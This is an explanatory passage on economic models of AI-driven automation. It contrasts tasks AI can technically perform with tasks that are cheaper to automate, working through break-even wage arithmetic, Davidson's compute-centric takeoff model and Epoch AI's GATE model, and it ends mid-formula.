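# Technically automatable and economically automated tasks in models of AI-driven growth

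## Two conditions for automating a task: capability and cost

Models of AI-driven growth describe how AI changes output, wages and investment by taking over work that people do now. Many of them divide the economy's work into tasks, such as checking an invoice or reading an X-ray, and assign a task to AI at a given date if it meets two conditions. An AI system must be able to do the task, and running the system must cost less than paying a person for the same work.

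A task can meet the capability condition and fail the cost condition. Suppose an AI system checks supplier invoices as accurately as a clerk does, and uses $10 of computer time to do an hour of the clerk's work. A firm that pays its clerks $25 an hour saves money by switching. A firm in a poorer country that pays $6 an hour would lose money by switching, so it keeps its clerks. Invoice checking is a *technically automatable task* for both firms, because an existing AI system can do it to the required standard, whatever the system costs to run. It is an *economically automated task* only at the firm that pays $25, which gives the work to AI because AI does it more cheaply than a person once all deployment costs are counted.

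The forecast "AI will be able to do half of all office tasks by 2030" covers only capability. Employment and output change when firms hand the tasks over to AI, which also requires the cost to be low enough.

### Training a model and running it

One cost of automating a task is computation, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Training compute* is the computation a developer uses once to create a model, adjusting its parameters (billions or trillions of numbers) until it performs well on large amounts of data. *Runtime compute*, also called inference compute, is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model.

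*GATE* (2025), a model of automation and growth from the research institute Epoch AI, treats training an AI as a fixed cost and running it as a variable cost. Training produces a set of parameters that the developer can copy at almost no expense. The parameters are non-rival, meaning that one user's copy takes nothing away from another's. But a chip that spends an hour on one firm's invoices cannot spend the same hour on another firm's. If a developer spends $1 billion on training and sells a billion hours of the AI's work, training costs $1 per hour sold. At 100 billion hours, it costs one cent. The chip time needed for each hour of work does not fall as the developer sells more hours.

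Training cost does not count in deciding whether to give a task to an existing model, since the developer has already spent the money. It matters earlier, when the developer decides whether to build the model. It can also affect customers through the price, because a developer that wants to recover its training costs has to charge more than the cost of running the model. Epoch AI adds that the distinction between training and running is less clear in practice, because developers keep training models after release and sometimes release early versions while training continues. The two still differ economically, since extra training improves every copy of the model while extra running serves only one use.

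Algorithms also improve, so each FLOP accomplishes more than it used to. *Effective compute* accounts for this by multiplying physical computation by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Tom Davidson's 2023 study for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, examines how quickly AI might go from handling a fifth of cognitive tasks to handling all of them. As an illustration, it suggests that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Epoch AI cites studies in which the training compute needed for a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. Unlike a better chip design, better software increases the effective compute of chips already in use.

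The *runtime requirement* of a task is the runtime compute needed to match the output of one human worker on it. Epoch AI assumes that harder tasks have higher requirements, and divides the runtime compute assigned to a task by its requirement to get a number of *digital workers*. If the requirement is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, hardware that delivers 10¹⁸ FLOP/s amounts to 100 digital workers.

### The break-even rule

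Write q for the runtime requirement in FLOP/s, p for the price of having one FLOP/s of computing capacity for an hour, and w for what an hour of a person's work costs the employer. AI is cheaper when

q × p < w.

The product on the left is the *break-even wage*, at which AI and a person cost the same for the same work. The task goes to AI only when the person's wage is above that level.

Davidson's best guess is that an AI able to do practically any cognitive task as well as a human professional would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, using 2020 algorithms. For hardware, Epoch AI uses the NVIDIA H100, the leading chip for AI training when it wrote, which costs about $30,000 and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. One digital worker would then need ten chips, costing $300,000. Epoch AI also estimates that computing hardware depreciates by around 30% a year through wear and obsolescence. By this rough calculation,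 the ten chips lose $90,000 in value in a year, or a little over $10 for each of the year's 8,760 hours.

This is the $10 an hour from the invoice example, which is below typical wages in rich countries and above typical wages in poor ones. It is a rough estimate because the runtime requirement is a guess and the break-even wage is proportional to it. A tenfold change in either direction would decide whether AI is cheaper than human labor for most jobs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s the break-even wage would be about $1 an hour, and at 10¹⁷ it would be about $100, which is more than most professionals earn.

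The calculation also covers nothing except the wearing-out of chips that never stop working. Several omissions push the true cost up:

- **Money tied up.** Interest at 5% on $300,000 is $15,000 a year, which adds about $1.70 an hour.
- **Everything around the chips.** Epoch AI lists cooling, power delivery, fast connections between chips, electricity, maintenance, software development and specialised staff among the costs that large installations add.
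- **Idle time.** If the ten chips work only the clerk's 40 hours a week, the same $90,000 spreads over 2,080 hours and comes to about $43 an hour. An owner avoids this by finding other work for the chips at night, which is one reason to rent computing capacity by the hour.
- **Errors.** An AI system sometimes fails, and someone has to check its work and redo what it got wrong.

Later software, however, lowers the cost, possibly by a lot. The figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is based on 2020 algorithms. Davidson cautiously assumes that the efficiency of the relevant algorithms doubles every two and a half years. His estimate is for training, but if the efficiency of running AI improved at the same pace, it would double twice in five years and cut the $10 to about $2.50.

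The rule also makes two less obvious simplifications. It treats q as a fixed property of the task, but a model can often do better with more runtime compute, for instance by producing many candidate answers and keeping the best. Some tasks may therefore be feasible only at high cost, in which case capability and cost are no longer separate tests. The rule also takes p as given, which is reasonable for one firm buying a few chips but wrong for a whole economy. Ten million digital workers would need 100 million H100s, which would cost $3 trillion at $30,000 each, and an order of that size would drive up the price. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the cost of new computing capacity rises more than proportionally with the rate at which the world adds it.

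Davidson makes a related distinction between tasks AI can "readily perform" and tasks it can "readily automate". AI can readily perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. It can readily automate the task if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it now. Even "readily perform" requires the changes to be profitable, so it is a stricter condition than technical automatability.

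### The same two conditions in older economics

The cost condition predates models of AI-driven growth. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, modelled inventions that reduce the labour needed for production but raise the capital needed, and found that only countries with high productivity adopt them. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, explain that this result depends on wages, because producers prefer workers to machines unless wages are high enough.

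Their own version of the model makes the choice explicit. A worker makes one unit of good j in one period and earns the wage w. A machine also makes one unit, and building it takes k(j) units of capital, where k is larger for goods that are harder to mechanise. The machine wears out completely within the period, so its owner has to recover the capital plus interest, a factor of R = 1 + the interest rate. Producers use the machine only if

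R × k(j) ≤ w.

This is the break-even rule in different notation. The capital in the machine corresponds to the ten chips, and R stands for depreciation and interest, here with a depreciation rate of 100% instead of 30%.

A machine costs roughly the same everywhere, but only producers who face high wages buy it. Adoption therefore raises productivity where it was already high and widens the gap between countries, as Zeira finds. *Machines as Engines of Growth* describes the corresponding process within one economy, in which high wages encourage producers to use machines and the use of machines raises wages. This process never starts in an economy that is too unproductive at the outset. Monopoly power can also prevent it from starting by holding wages down.

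Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, combine feasibility and cost in a single expression. (The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2018 as "The Race between Man and Machine".) Put all tasks in a row, so that people's advantage over machines grows from left to right. Let γ(i) be the amount of task i that a worker gets done in an hour, which rises along the row. A unit of capital gets one unit done per hour on any task that machines can do at all, and costs R to rent. One unit of task i then costs R by machine and w/γ(i) by hand. The cost by hand falls from left to right while the cost by machine stays level, so the two are equal at one point. Call it C, the cost limit:

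w/γ(C) = R.

Machines are cheaper to the left of C. Technology imposes a limit of its own, F, the last task that any machine can do. The automated range ends at A, the lower of the two:

A = min(F, C).

In an example with invented numbers, tasks run from 0 to 100, and a worker's hourly output rises evenly from 1 unit at task 0 to 5 units at task 100. The wage is $30 an hour and the rent on capital is $10. At task 50, a worker makes 3 units an hour, so labor costs $10 a unit, the same as the rent on capital, and C = 50. If machines can do tasks up to 30, firms automate all of them, and capability is the limit. If machines can do tasks up to 80, firms still stop at 50, and people keep doing the tasks between 50 and 80 even though they are technically automatable.

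In the second case, extending the feasible range from 80 to 90 would not change who does the work. A drop in the rent on capital from $10 to $7.50 would move C to 75 and shift a quarter of all tasks to machines. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) makes the general point that, in models of this family, automation can come from cheaper machines or better ones. For AI, bigger training runs mainly move F, while cheaper chips and more efficient ways of running models move C.

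The wage depends on how much firms have automated. If the wage in the example falls from $30 to $20, C falls from 50 to 25, and firms give some automated tasks back to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation may lower wages when the stock of capital is fixed. In Nakamura and Zeira's model, the wage depends on how many kinds of work remain for people, since a larger number leaves fewer workers crowded into each. For firms in the model to keep buying every new machine, new tasks for people have to appear faster than machines take over old ones. Nakamura and Zeira adopt the working assumption that firms buy every new machine, and derive the required pace of new tasks from it. That assumption suits a study of unemployment, but a model of AI that adopts it cannot represent the gap between the tasks machines can do and the tasks worth automating.

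### Cheaper, but not yet adopted

A task can meet both conditions and still be done by a person for years, because managers have to learn that the AI system exists, come to trust it, reorganise the work around it, and sometimes wait for a regulator. In a model without these adoption delays, a task becomes economically automated as soon as AI is the cheaper option, though in practice firms may switch much later.

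Delay and cost are easy to confuse because the same obstacle can produce both. For example, the engineering needed to connect an invoice system to a firm's accounts is a deployment cost. If it is large enough, AI is not cheaper than the firm's clerk, and the firm is right to keep the clerk. But if the cost is small and the firm still takes three years to do the work, that is delay. Seeing people do a task that AI could do is not enough to tell whether cost or delay is the reason.

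Both models leave out most of the delay in adopting AI. Davidson assumes no lag between developing an AI system and deploying it, and lists this as a limitation of his framework. He expects AI's impact to trail its capabilities in general, partly because of human caution, though superhuman AI might later remove such obstacles abruptly. He expects shorter lags in AI research and chip production, where there are fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner allocates computing capacity and labour to benefit society as a whole, and gives work to AI as soon as doing so pays. Epoch AI describes the result as a benchmark with minimal frictions. The automation dates from either model are therefore closer to when AI could profitably take over the work than to when firms would let it.

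There are three main views of the cost condition. Davidson thinks runtime compute will rarely limit automation. In Epoch AI's model, running AI and training it draw on the same compute budget. Cost studies from MIT and elsewhere suggest that, because of deployment costs, people will keep doing many technically automatable tasks for years. These views differ on how far runtime compute can replace training compute, how fast the price of a given capability falls, how much AI costs compared with a person on real work, and whether there will be enough compute and which tasks will get it.

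## The view that runtime compute will be plentiful: Davidson's takeoff model

The hardware used to train an AI system can also run the system once training ends. If training took an enormous amount of computation, that hardware can run an enormous number of copies. This is the strongest reason to expect plentiful runtime compute. It also helps explain why Davidson reports that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck to automation" in the Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind his 2023 study.

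A digital worker that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s uses about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a year. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI (artificial general intelligence), his term for AI that can do practically every cognitive task, would take 10³⁶ FLOP, about three trillion times as much. If the training took a year, the same hardware could then run about three trillion digital workers for a year, or several hundred for every person alive.

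### From training compute to automated tasks

The model advances in steps of time. At each step it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run so far:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

Software here means the efficiency of algorithms relative to those of 2020. Effective compute determines how many tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, 10³² FLOP of effective compute produces AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ FLOP produces AI that can perform all of them. The ratio between the two is the *effective FLOP gap*, which is 10,000 in this scenario, or four orders of magnitude. The model interpolates for shares between 20% and 100%.

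Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it goes to labour, so AI that took over 20% of the work would do about $10 trillion worth of work a year.

The evidence for a gap of 10,000 is weak, and Davidson considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 used about 300 times the training compute of its predecessor, GPT-2. Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. A 10% larger human brain is associated with about five extra IQ points. By what he calls a heroic extrapolation, a tenfold larger brain would add 120 points, enough to cross the gap with perhaps 100 times the training compute. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*,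 a reviewer of his draft argues that several of these figures are lower limits on the gap, so Davidson should take the highest of them rather than average them, as he seems to do.

In the model, being able to perform a task is only the first requirement for automating it. In the full version of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson gives the example of an AI that can readily perform half of all cognitive tasks but cannot readily automate them, because there is only enough runtime compute to run one copy.

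To automate a task, AI has to produce more of it than people did before. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. Write C for the runtime compute available for the task, q for its runtime requirement and L for the number of people doing it. The condition is then

C / q > L.

In the model, slightly above this level, everyone who used to write emails can profitably move to a task that AI has not yet taken over. Those moves increase the number of digital workers needed to automate later tasks. Suppose 100 people divide their time equally among ten tasks. Replacing them at the first task takes slightly more than ten digital workers. By the time AI has taken over five tasks, the 100 people are working on the other five, and replacing them at the next one takes more than 20.

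More copies of the AI are useful even after it has met this condition. If AI automates half of all tasks and only matches the earlier human output on them, people can put twice as much work into the other half, and Davidson estimates that GDP doubles. With unlimited copies on the automated half, he estimates it could rise eightfold. Automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies GDP by at least 1/(1 − x) and by at most the cube of that number. The cube reflects his guess about how much the tasks still done by people limit GDP.

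Software and hardware research speed up in the same way, and both increase the effective compute of later training runs. The model also assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, after which spending on chips and research grows faster. With Davidson's best guesses, going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes about 12 years if AI does not help with any of this work and about five years if it does.

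### Counting the copies

The number of copies depends on the training compute, the length of the training run and the runtime requirement. For a one-year run, dividing the training compute by the number of seconds in a year gives the required hardware speed. Dividing that speed by the runtime requirement gives the number of copies.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware speed (FLOP/s) | Copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each | Copies if smaller models need less |
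|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 3 × 10²⁰ | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 10³² | 3 × 10²⁴ | 300 million | 30 billion |
| 10³⁶ | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 trillion | 3 trillion |

The last column accounts for the fact that systems that take less computation to train are usually smaller, so they also need less computation to run. A model ten times as large needs about ten times the computation per use, but developers also train it on more data, so its training compute might be 100 times as high. Runtime compute then grows with the square root of training compute. An AI that took 10²⁸ FLOP to train, a hundred-millionth of 10³⁶, would need a ten-thousandth of the runtime compute, or 10¹² FLOP/s.

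Davidson's own estimate is about 10 trillion AGIs, roughly three times the figure in the bottom row. A four-month training run would explain the difference, because finishing the same computation in a third of the time takes three times the hardware. He assumes four months in a worked example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, where AGI takes only 10³² FLOP to train and its developer uses 10% of the training hardware to run copies that do software research. This gives 100 million AI researchers, compared with the roughly 20,000 high-quality human researchers he counted in the field at the time.

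These figures count only the chips used in training. Davidson puts the realistic maximum for one training run at about 10% of the world's computing capacity over a year, so the world could run at least ten times as many copies as the table shows.

The surplus is much smaller at the beginning of the transition than at the end. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, so a fifth of their work is equivalent to about 700 million full-time jobs. At a fixed requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per copy, the hardware from a 10³² FLOP training run supports 300 million copies. Because the copies can work around the clock, each can work about as many hours as four full-time employees. Replacing a fifth of human work would therefore use more than half of their capacity. The surplus also depends on the effective FLOP gap. If the gap were eight orders of magnitude instead of four, with AGI still requiring 10³⁶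 FLOP, the first AI able to perform 20% of tasks would take only 10²⁸ FLOP to train. The hardware from that run would support 30,000 copies at the same fixed requirement.

If AGI takes only 10²⁸ FLOP to train, as in the first row, its developer could run about 30,000 AGIs, roughly as many as there were human researchers in the field. Davidson writes that his argument weakens below 10²⁸ FLOP, because there may not be enough AGIs to speed up research significantly. An estimate he commissioned for the *Takeoff speeds report* put the combined capacity of the world's discrete graphics chips at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, enough for only about 60,000 digital workers running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. A developer who reached AGI with that much hardware would have had a system able to do every cognitive task, but too few chips to replace the workforce of one large company.

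People who expect AGI soon because they think it is easy to train therefore have more reason to worry about runtime compute than people who expect it late. The 300 million copies in the last column would ease that worry, since they would be plenty for research and enough to start automating the wider economy. But there would be that many copies only if the AI that is easy to train also takes little compute to run.

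#### Software that helps only with training

Another weak point in the calculation is its treatment of software. Both the 10³⁶ and the 10¹⁶ assume 2020 algorithms. By the time anyone trains AGI, a large part of the 10³⁶ would come from better algorithms instead of more chips. This doesn't change the count if those algorithms reduce the computation needed to run AI by the same factor. But Davidson notes that training and runtime efficiency may improve at different rates, for example if a new algorithm reduces only the computation needed for training.

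Most of the surplus could disappear if software improvements made training more efficient but not running the model. If software efficiency doubles every two and a half years, as Davidson conservatively assumes, it rises about a thousandfold between 2020 and 2045. A training run equivalent to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 software would then take 10³³ physical FLOP in 2045, and hardware able to do that in a year runs at about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s. If none of the improvement applied to running the model, this hardware would support three billion copies instead of three trillion. Three billion is close to the size of the human workforce, so there would be no spare compute for the AI to think longer or do work that nobody does today.

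A footnote in the full report also suggests a smaller surplus than the summary's 10 trillion. In the simulations, the world is "not too far off" being able to run a billion AGIs when it first trains one, and can typically run 10 billion within two years. Some of the simulations have lower training requirements, which would produce numbers of this size. A 10³² run supports 300 million copies, and a 10³³ run supports three billion.

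### Where the two guesses come from

The training requirement comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, which estimates how much computation it would take to train very capable AI with 2020 algorithms, based on comparisons with living things and trends in machine learning. Her median estimate is 10³⁵ FLOP for "transformative AI", meaning AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster. Davidson raises it to 10³⁶ in the *Takeoff speeds report* because he thinks AGI is harder to train than transformative AI.

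The runtime requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is ten times the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Davidson describes as a standard median estimate for the human brain. He doubts how meaningful it is to measure a brain in FLOP/s. He considers 10¹⁶ too high for some tasks, since a calculator does arithmetic with a tiny fraction of the computation a brain would need, and he thinks GPT-3 was already far more efficient than a person at writing poems.

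The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* distrusts comparisons of this kind, and would not be surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% of its cortical synapses (the connections between nerve cells), perhaps because they have less noise and work faster. AI would then need less compute to run than Davidson assumes. It would probably also need less compute to train, so the first AGI would arrive when the world had less hardware.

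An error in the runtime guess matters less for the number of copies than an error in the training guess. If training took 10³⁶ FLOP, the training hardware could run about as many copies as there are human workers even if each copy needed 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a thousand times the best guess. If training took 10³¹ FLOP, the hardware could run only 30 million copies at the best-guess runtime requirement of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Davidson also ran the model with a median training requirement of about 10³¹ FLOP, because some people consider his own median too high. This moved the median date for full automation from 2043 to about 2034.

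### Using the surplus to train less

Three trillion digital workers are far more than would be needed to replace everyone now working. Davidson suggests that developers could use the surplus compute to give the model longer to "think", and so make do with a smaller training run. He writes that a training run ten times too small for AGI might be enough if the model had 100 times as long to think.

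Davidson gives a larger example in a footnote. A developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of what AGI requires, and has enough hardware to run 100 billion AGIs. That is about as much hardware as a training run of that size would need to finish in four months. Running the weaker model on this hardware might produce as much output as 1 billion AGIs, so using 100 times less training compute reduces output by a factor of 100. At the less favourable rate, where ten times less training requires 100 times more runtime compute, output would fall by a factor of 10,000, to the equivalent of only 10 million AGIs.

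Davidson thinks this trade-off could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including it in the model makes his best-guess dates about five years earlier.

The draft under review had the trade-off switched off. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* lists this among its most serious criticisms, because the results are very sensitive to the trade-off and developers would surely use it in practice. The draft said that experiments supported trading "at least a few" orders of magnitude and that theory seemed to allow the trade almost without limit, but the reviewer's own theoretical analysis gave a limit of about three orders of magnitude. The model caps the trade-off, and Davidson ranks this cap seventh and last among the parameters that matter most for the length of the transition. The cap has more influence on when the transition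 happens.

The trade-off between training and runtime compute makes it harder to defend the claim that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck. A developer who has models think for longer reaches full capability earlier, but has less hardware at that point and needs more of it for each unit of work. In the example with 10³⁴ FLOP, the equivalent of 1 billion AGIs is plenty for research, but if each does the work of one full-time employee, that is fewer than the number of people now working. The more the developer relies on long thinking to reach full capability sooner, the more likely runtime compute is to become a bottleneck again.

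### Price

The condition C / q > L compares quantities and does not include a price. Davidson explains in the *Takeoff speeds report* that he left price out because he expects AI to cost less than a person by the time it can do a given task. When he wrote, renting an A100, a chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, cost about $1 an hour. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, ten of these chips would match it for about $10 an hour, and computation keeps getting cheaper.

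This calculation uses the estimate for the brain. At his own figure for AGI, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same rental price gives $100 an hour, too much for most jobs. The gap might close before AGI arrives, because ten times cheaper computation would bring the cost back to $10. But it means that the argument depends on future price declines more than the $10 suggests. (The estimate of $10 an hour for the invoice clerk used 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and a newer chip, and covered only the chip's loss of value.)

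Davidson gives two caveats. First, demand for chips could push their price back up once AI is adding trillions of dollars to the economy, and the supply of chips would then limit how many AIs the world can run. He did not analyse how large this effect could be, and his model leaves out the rise in chip prices that he expects after investors recognise AI's economic potential. Second, AI may be very expensive to run when it can first do a valuable task, and become cheaper later. In that case, he considers the date when automation becomes profitable more meaningful than the date when AI can first do the task.

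The training-runtime trade-off makes this second situation more likely. If an AI matches a person only by thinking 100 times as long, its cost rises from $10 an hour to $1,000. An AI company might pay that for research that improves its next model, but nobody would pay it to check invoices. The trade-off shortens Davidson's forecast by five years, but that reduction may therefore apply to a few very valuable tasks and hardly at all to ordinary office work.

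However, a large surplus would lower the price of compute. Owners of chips with no better use gain from renting them out at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep. The economy can also use only so much extra cognitive work. Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs, with no additional machines or buildings, would raise GDP only about sixfold. If there were hardware for three trillion AGIs, many of them would add very little, so the rent on a chip should be low. This is a good reply for the late stage of the transition if AGI is hard to train, but it is weaker for the first 20% of tasks, when the surplus is small.

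### Integration and delay

Davidson's word "readily" excludes an AI that could do a task only after people reorganised a lot of work around it, so it already accounts for part of the cost of putting AI to work.

In the model, these obstacles affect how capable AI has to be. Davidson argues in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that handing over a fifth of someone's job is difficult because the tasks depend on each other and the workplace expects one person to know the whole context. Companies normally solve this by restructuring, which typically takes decades. If AI improves too quickly for that, it may have to be almost good enough to do the whole job before it can readily do a fifth of it. Davidson therefore chooses a smaller effective FLOP gap than he would otherwise.

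This is reasonable for obstacles that a more capable AI would overcome, but some integration costs may remain however capable it is. An insurer might spend $5 per hour of AI work on checking results, keeping records for the regulator and maintaining the connection to its old databases. If its employees cost $12 an hour, the AI must cost less than $7 an hour to run. The insurer would buy only models that are cheap to run, even if a slower and more expensive one did the job better. If many customers are in this position, a smaller training run with longer thinking has little commercial value and less effect on when tasks are automated in the wider economy.

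Firms may also hand work over to AI earlier than the model allows. Replacing a person is profitable whenever the savings exceed the loss from lower quality, so a company might accept an AI that handles customer complaints somewhat worse than its staff if the AI costs a tenth as much. Because the model requires AI to produce more than people did, it would miss this kind of automation or date it too late. It would also overestimate the effect on GDP, because the company's profits rise while customers get worse service.

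The missing deployment lag makes a larger difference. If AI is under reliable human control, Davidson expects it to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% of tasks to doing more than 95%. Computers and the internet took decades to affect growth noticeably, and he expects workers whose jobs are at risk to try to block the change. He describes these as weakly held guesses.

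Davidson's final estimates partly account for this by lengthening the transition by about 30% for delays in deploying AI for research, in moving people to other work and in development tasks such as gathering data. The reviewer, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, doubts that adjusting other parameters can replace modelling the lag itself. In some simulations, better software produces more AI researchers, who improve the software faster and faster. That acceleration is possible only if the delay between inventing an improvement and using it shrinks towards zero. The reviewer wants Davidson either to argue that the delay would shrink this way or to include it in the model.

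The study's forecasts date from June 2023 and span a wide range. In 10,000 simulations, the median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance by 2029 and a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2100.

Plentiful computing capacity might also go to AI research first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson suggests that a company with the most advanced AI may prefer to use it to develop a better one before offering it to the rest of the economy, for as long as the company expects AI research to bring rapid gains. Its chips would then be used for research and the next training run, and other firms could find runtime compute scarce even though chips were plentiful.

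## The view that training and running AI compete for one compute budget: Epoch AI's GATE model

In GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, compute used for training is unavailable for running AI, and the split between the two can change every year. Davidson argues that runtime compute will be plentiful because the hardware used for a huge training run is free once the run ends, but a developer can always use that hardware for another training run instead.

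In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how to split compute between training and running AI. The planner also divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, new chips, hardware research and software research. The planner makes these choices to maximize a representative household's lifetime benefit from consumption, counting later years for less.

### The shared budget

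Compute used for training, plus compute used to run AI on all tasks, cannot exceed the compute available. Write C for the effective compute available in a year, D for the part that goes into training, and c(i) for the part that runs AI on task i. Then

D + ∫ c(i) di ≤ C.

The integral adds up the running compute over all tasks, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. All compute is measured as effective compute, so a software improvement benefits training and running equally.

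The largest training run, M, grows by whatever the planner puts into training:

dM/dt = D.

GATE treats all training as one continuous run that never loses earlier work. Developers often start again from scratch, but Epoch AI argues that training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions dominate the total. For example, if training compute quadruples every year, the latest year accounts for three quarters of all training compute used so far.

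At the start of 2025, the model has 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI. That is 200 times the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for the largest training run at that point, Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra. Training and running AI begin to compete for compute when the planner chooses to train on a much larger scale. Moving half of the 10²⁸ FLOP into training for one year would make the largest run about 100 times bigger and halve the work AI could do that year.

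The planner can enlarge the budget by buying chips, but doing so quickly is expensive. Under the model's default settings, adding chips at a rate that would double the world's stock in a year costs ten times as much per chip as adding them very slowly, and adding them at a rate that would quadruple the stock in a year costs 100 times as much.

### From the largest training run to the share of tasks AI can do

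AI can do the first 10% of tasks at the start of the simulation, a figure that makes simulated spending on compute match real spending. The share stays at 10% until the compute behind AI's capability passes a threshold. It then rises by an equal amount with every tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100%. Between those two points, the share f is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log E − log S) / (log Z − log S),

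where E is the compute behind the system's capability, S is the threshold, and Z is the compute needed for all tasks.

The default for Z is about 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which Epoch AI takes from the same biological-anchors report that Davidson used. That is almost 11 orders of magnitude above the largest training run in 2025. In the documentation for GATE's online version, Epoch AI assumes that the last 55% of this distance brings new automation, which puts S at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Each tenfold increase beyond S then adds about 15% of all tasks. Epoch AI describes its evidence for the 55% as weak.

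E can be larger than M, because extra runtime compute can make up for some missing training. The relation is

E = M × ι^(1/m).

Here ι, the *runtime multiplier*, is how many times more runtime compute the model may use on a task. The number m is how many orders of magnitude of runtime compute can replace one order of magnitude of training compute.

Epoch AI gives an example with a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP, a maximum multiplier of 100 and m = 2. The square root of 100 is 10, so the system is as capable as one trained with 10³¹ FLOP. The planner uses the extra running time only on tasks that need it, so allowing a high multiplier doesn't increase the compute used on easy tasks. Epoch AI therefore always calculates the automatable share with the multiplier at its maximum.

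The defaults keep m at 2, as in the example, but set the maximum multiplier much higher, at 100,000, with a range from 1,000 to 10 million. Epoch AI bases both on earlier research into the trade-off. The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so a run of 10³⁰ FLOP counts as more than 3 × 10³² FLOP. By the formula for f, AI can then do 39% of all tasks, whereas without the multiplier it could do only the 10% it started with.

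### What an under-trained model costs to run

The multiplier makes more tasks technically automatable, but the extra running time has to come out of the shared budget. The number of digital workers on task i is

N(i) = c(i) / q(i),

where q(i) is the task's runtime requirement. That requirement has a minimum, b(i), which applies if the largest training run was big enough for the task. If the run was too small, the model has to make up the difference by running longer:

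q(i) = b(i) × max(1, Z(i)/M)^m.

Z(i) is the training compute at which task i takes the least compute to run. The *max* keeps the penalty at 1 or more, so training a model beyond Z(i) doesn't further reduce the compute needed to run the task.

This example again uses the 10³⁰ run, with m = 2 and a maximum multiplier of 100, and applies the penalty to the digital worker that costs about $10 an hour at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

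| Training compute the task needs (FLOP) | Compared with the largest run | Penalty | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | same size | none | $10 |
| 3 × 10³⁰ | 3 times | 9 | $90 |
| 10³¹ | 10 times | 100 | $1,000 |
| 10³² | 100 times | 10,000, above the maximum | impossible |

The task that needs 10³¹ FLOP is technically automatable, so GATE includes it in the automatable share, even though almost no employer would give it to AI at $1,000 an hour.

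The example holds the minimum requirement fixed, whereas in the model it rises steeply with difficulty. The default is

b(i) = 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP per year.

Epoch AI bases its compute estimate for the easiest task on early neural networks that read printed characters, using roughly a million FLOP per character at 20 characters a second. For the hardest task, it starts from an estimate of the human brain's compute and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude, because brains are efficient. That gives 10²⁴ FLOP a year, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is three times Davidson's figure for AGI.

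GATE has no prices, but its starting hardware efficiency of 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar of chips makes a rough conversion possible. Counting only the 30% of their value that chips lose each year, the same method that gave $10 an hour, a digital worker would cost the following amounts in 2025:

| Task | Minimum runtime requirement | Hourly cost without a penalty | With a 100-fold penalty | With a 100,000-fold penalty |
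|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway along the row | 10¹² FLOP/s | $0.001 | $0.11 | $110 |
| Three quarters along | 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | $0.19 | $19 | $19,000 |
| Hardest | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | $34 | $3,400 | $3.4 million |

A model with enough training therefore does most tasks for almost nothing. Cost becomes an obstacle for the hardest tasks and wherever the penalty is large. The figures are very uncertain. Epoch AI allows requirements to rise from the easiest task to the hardest by two orders of magnitude more or less than its default, which alone would put the hardest task anywhere from $0.34 to $3,400 an hour without a penalty.

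The minimum also assumes that developers have *overtrained* the model, which means training a small model for longer than usual so that it needs less compute to run. Epoch AI attributes one of the five orders of magnitude in the maximum multiplier to not overtraining, and the other four to extra running time. A penalty of 10 may therefore mean only that the developer did not overtrain the model.

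### Why the remaining tasks matter for output

The amount of work done on an automatable task is the number of people plus the number of digital workers:

x(i) = L(i) + N(i).

On other tasks it is just L(i). GATE combines all tasks into one measure of labour,

X = (∫ x(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ),

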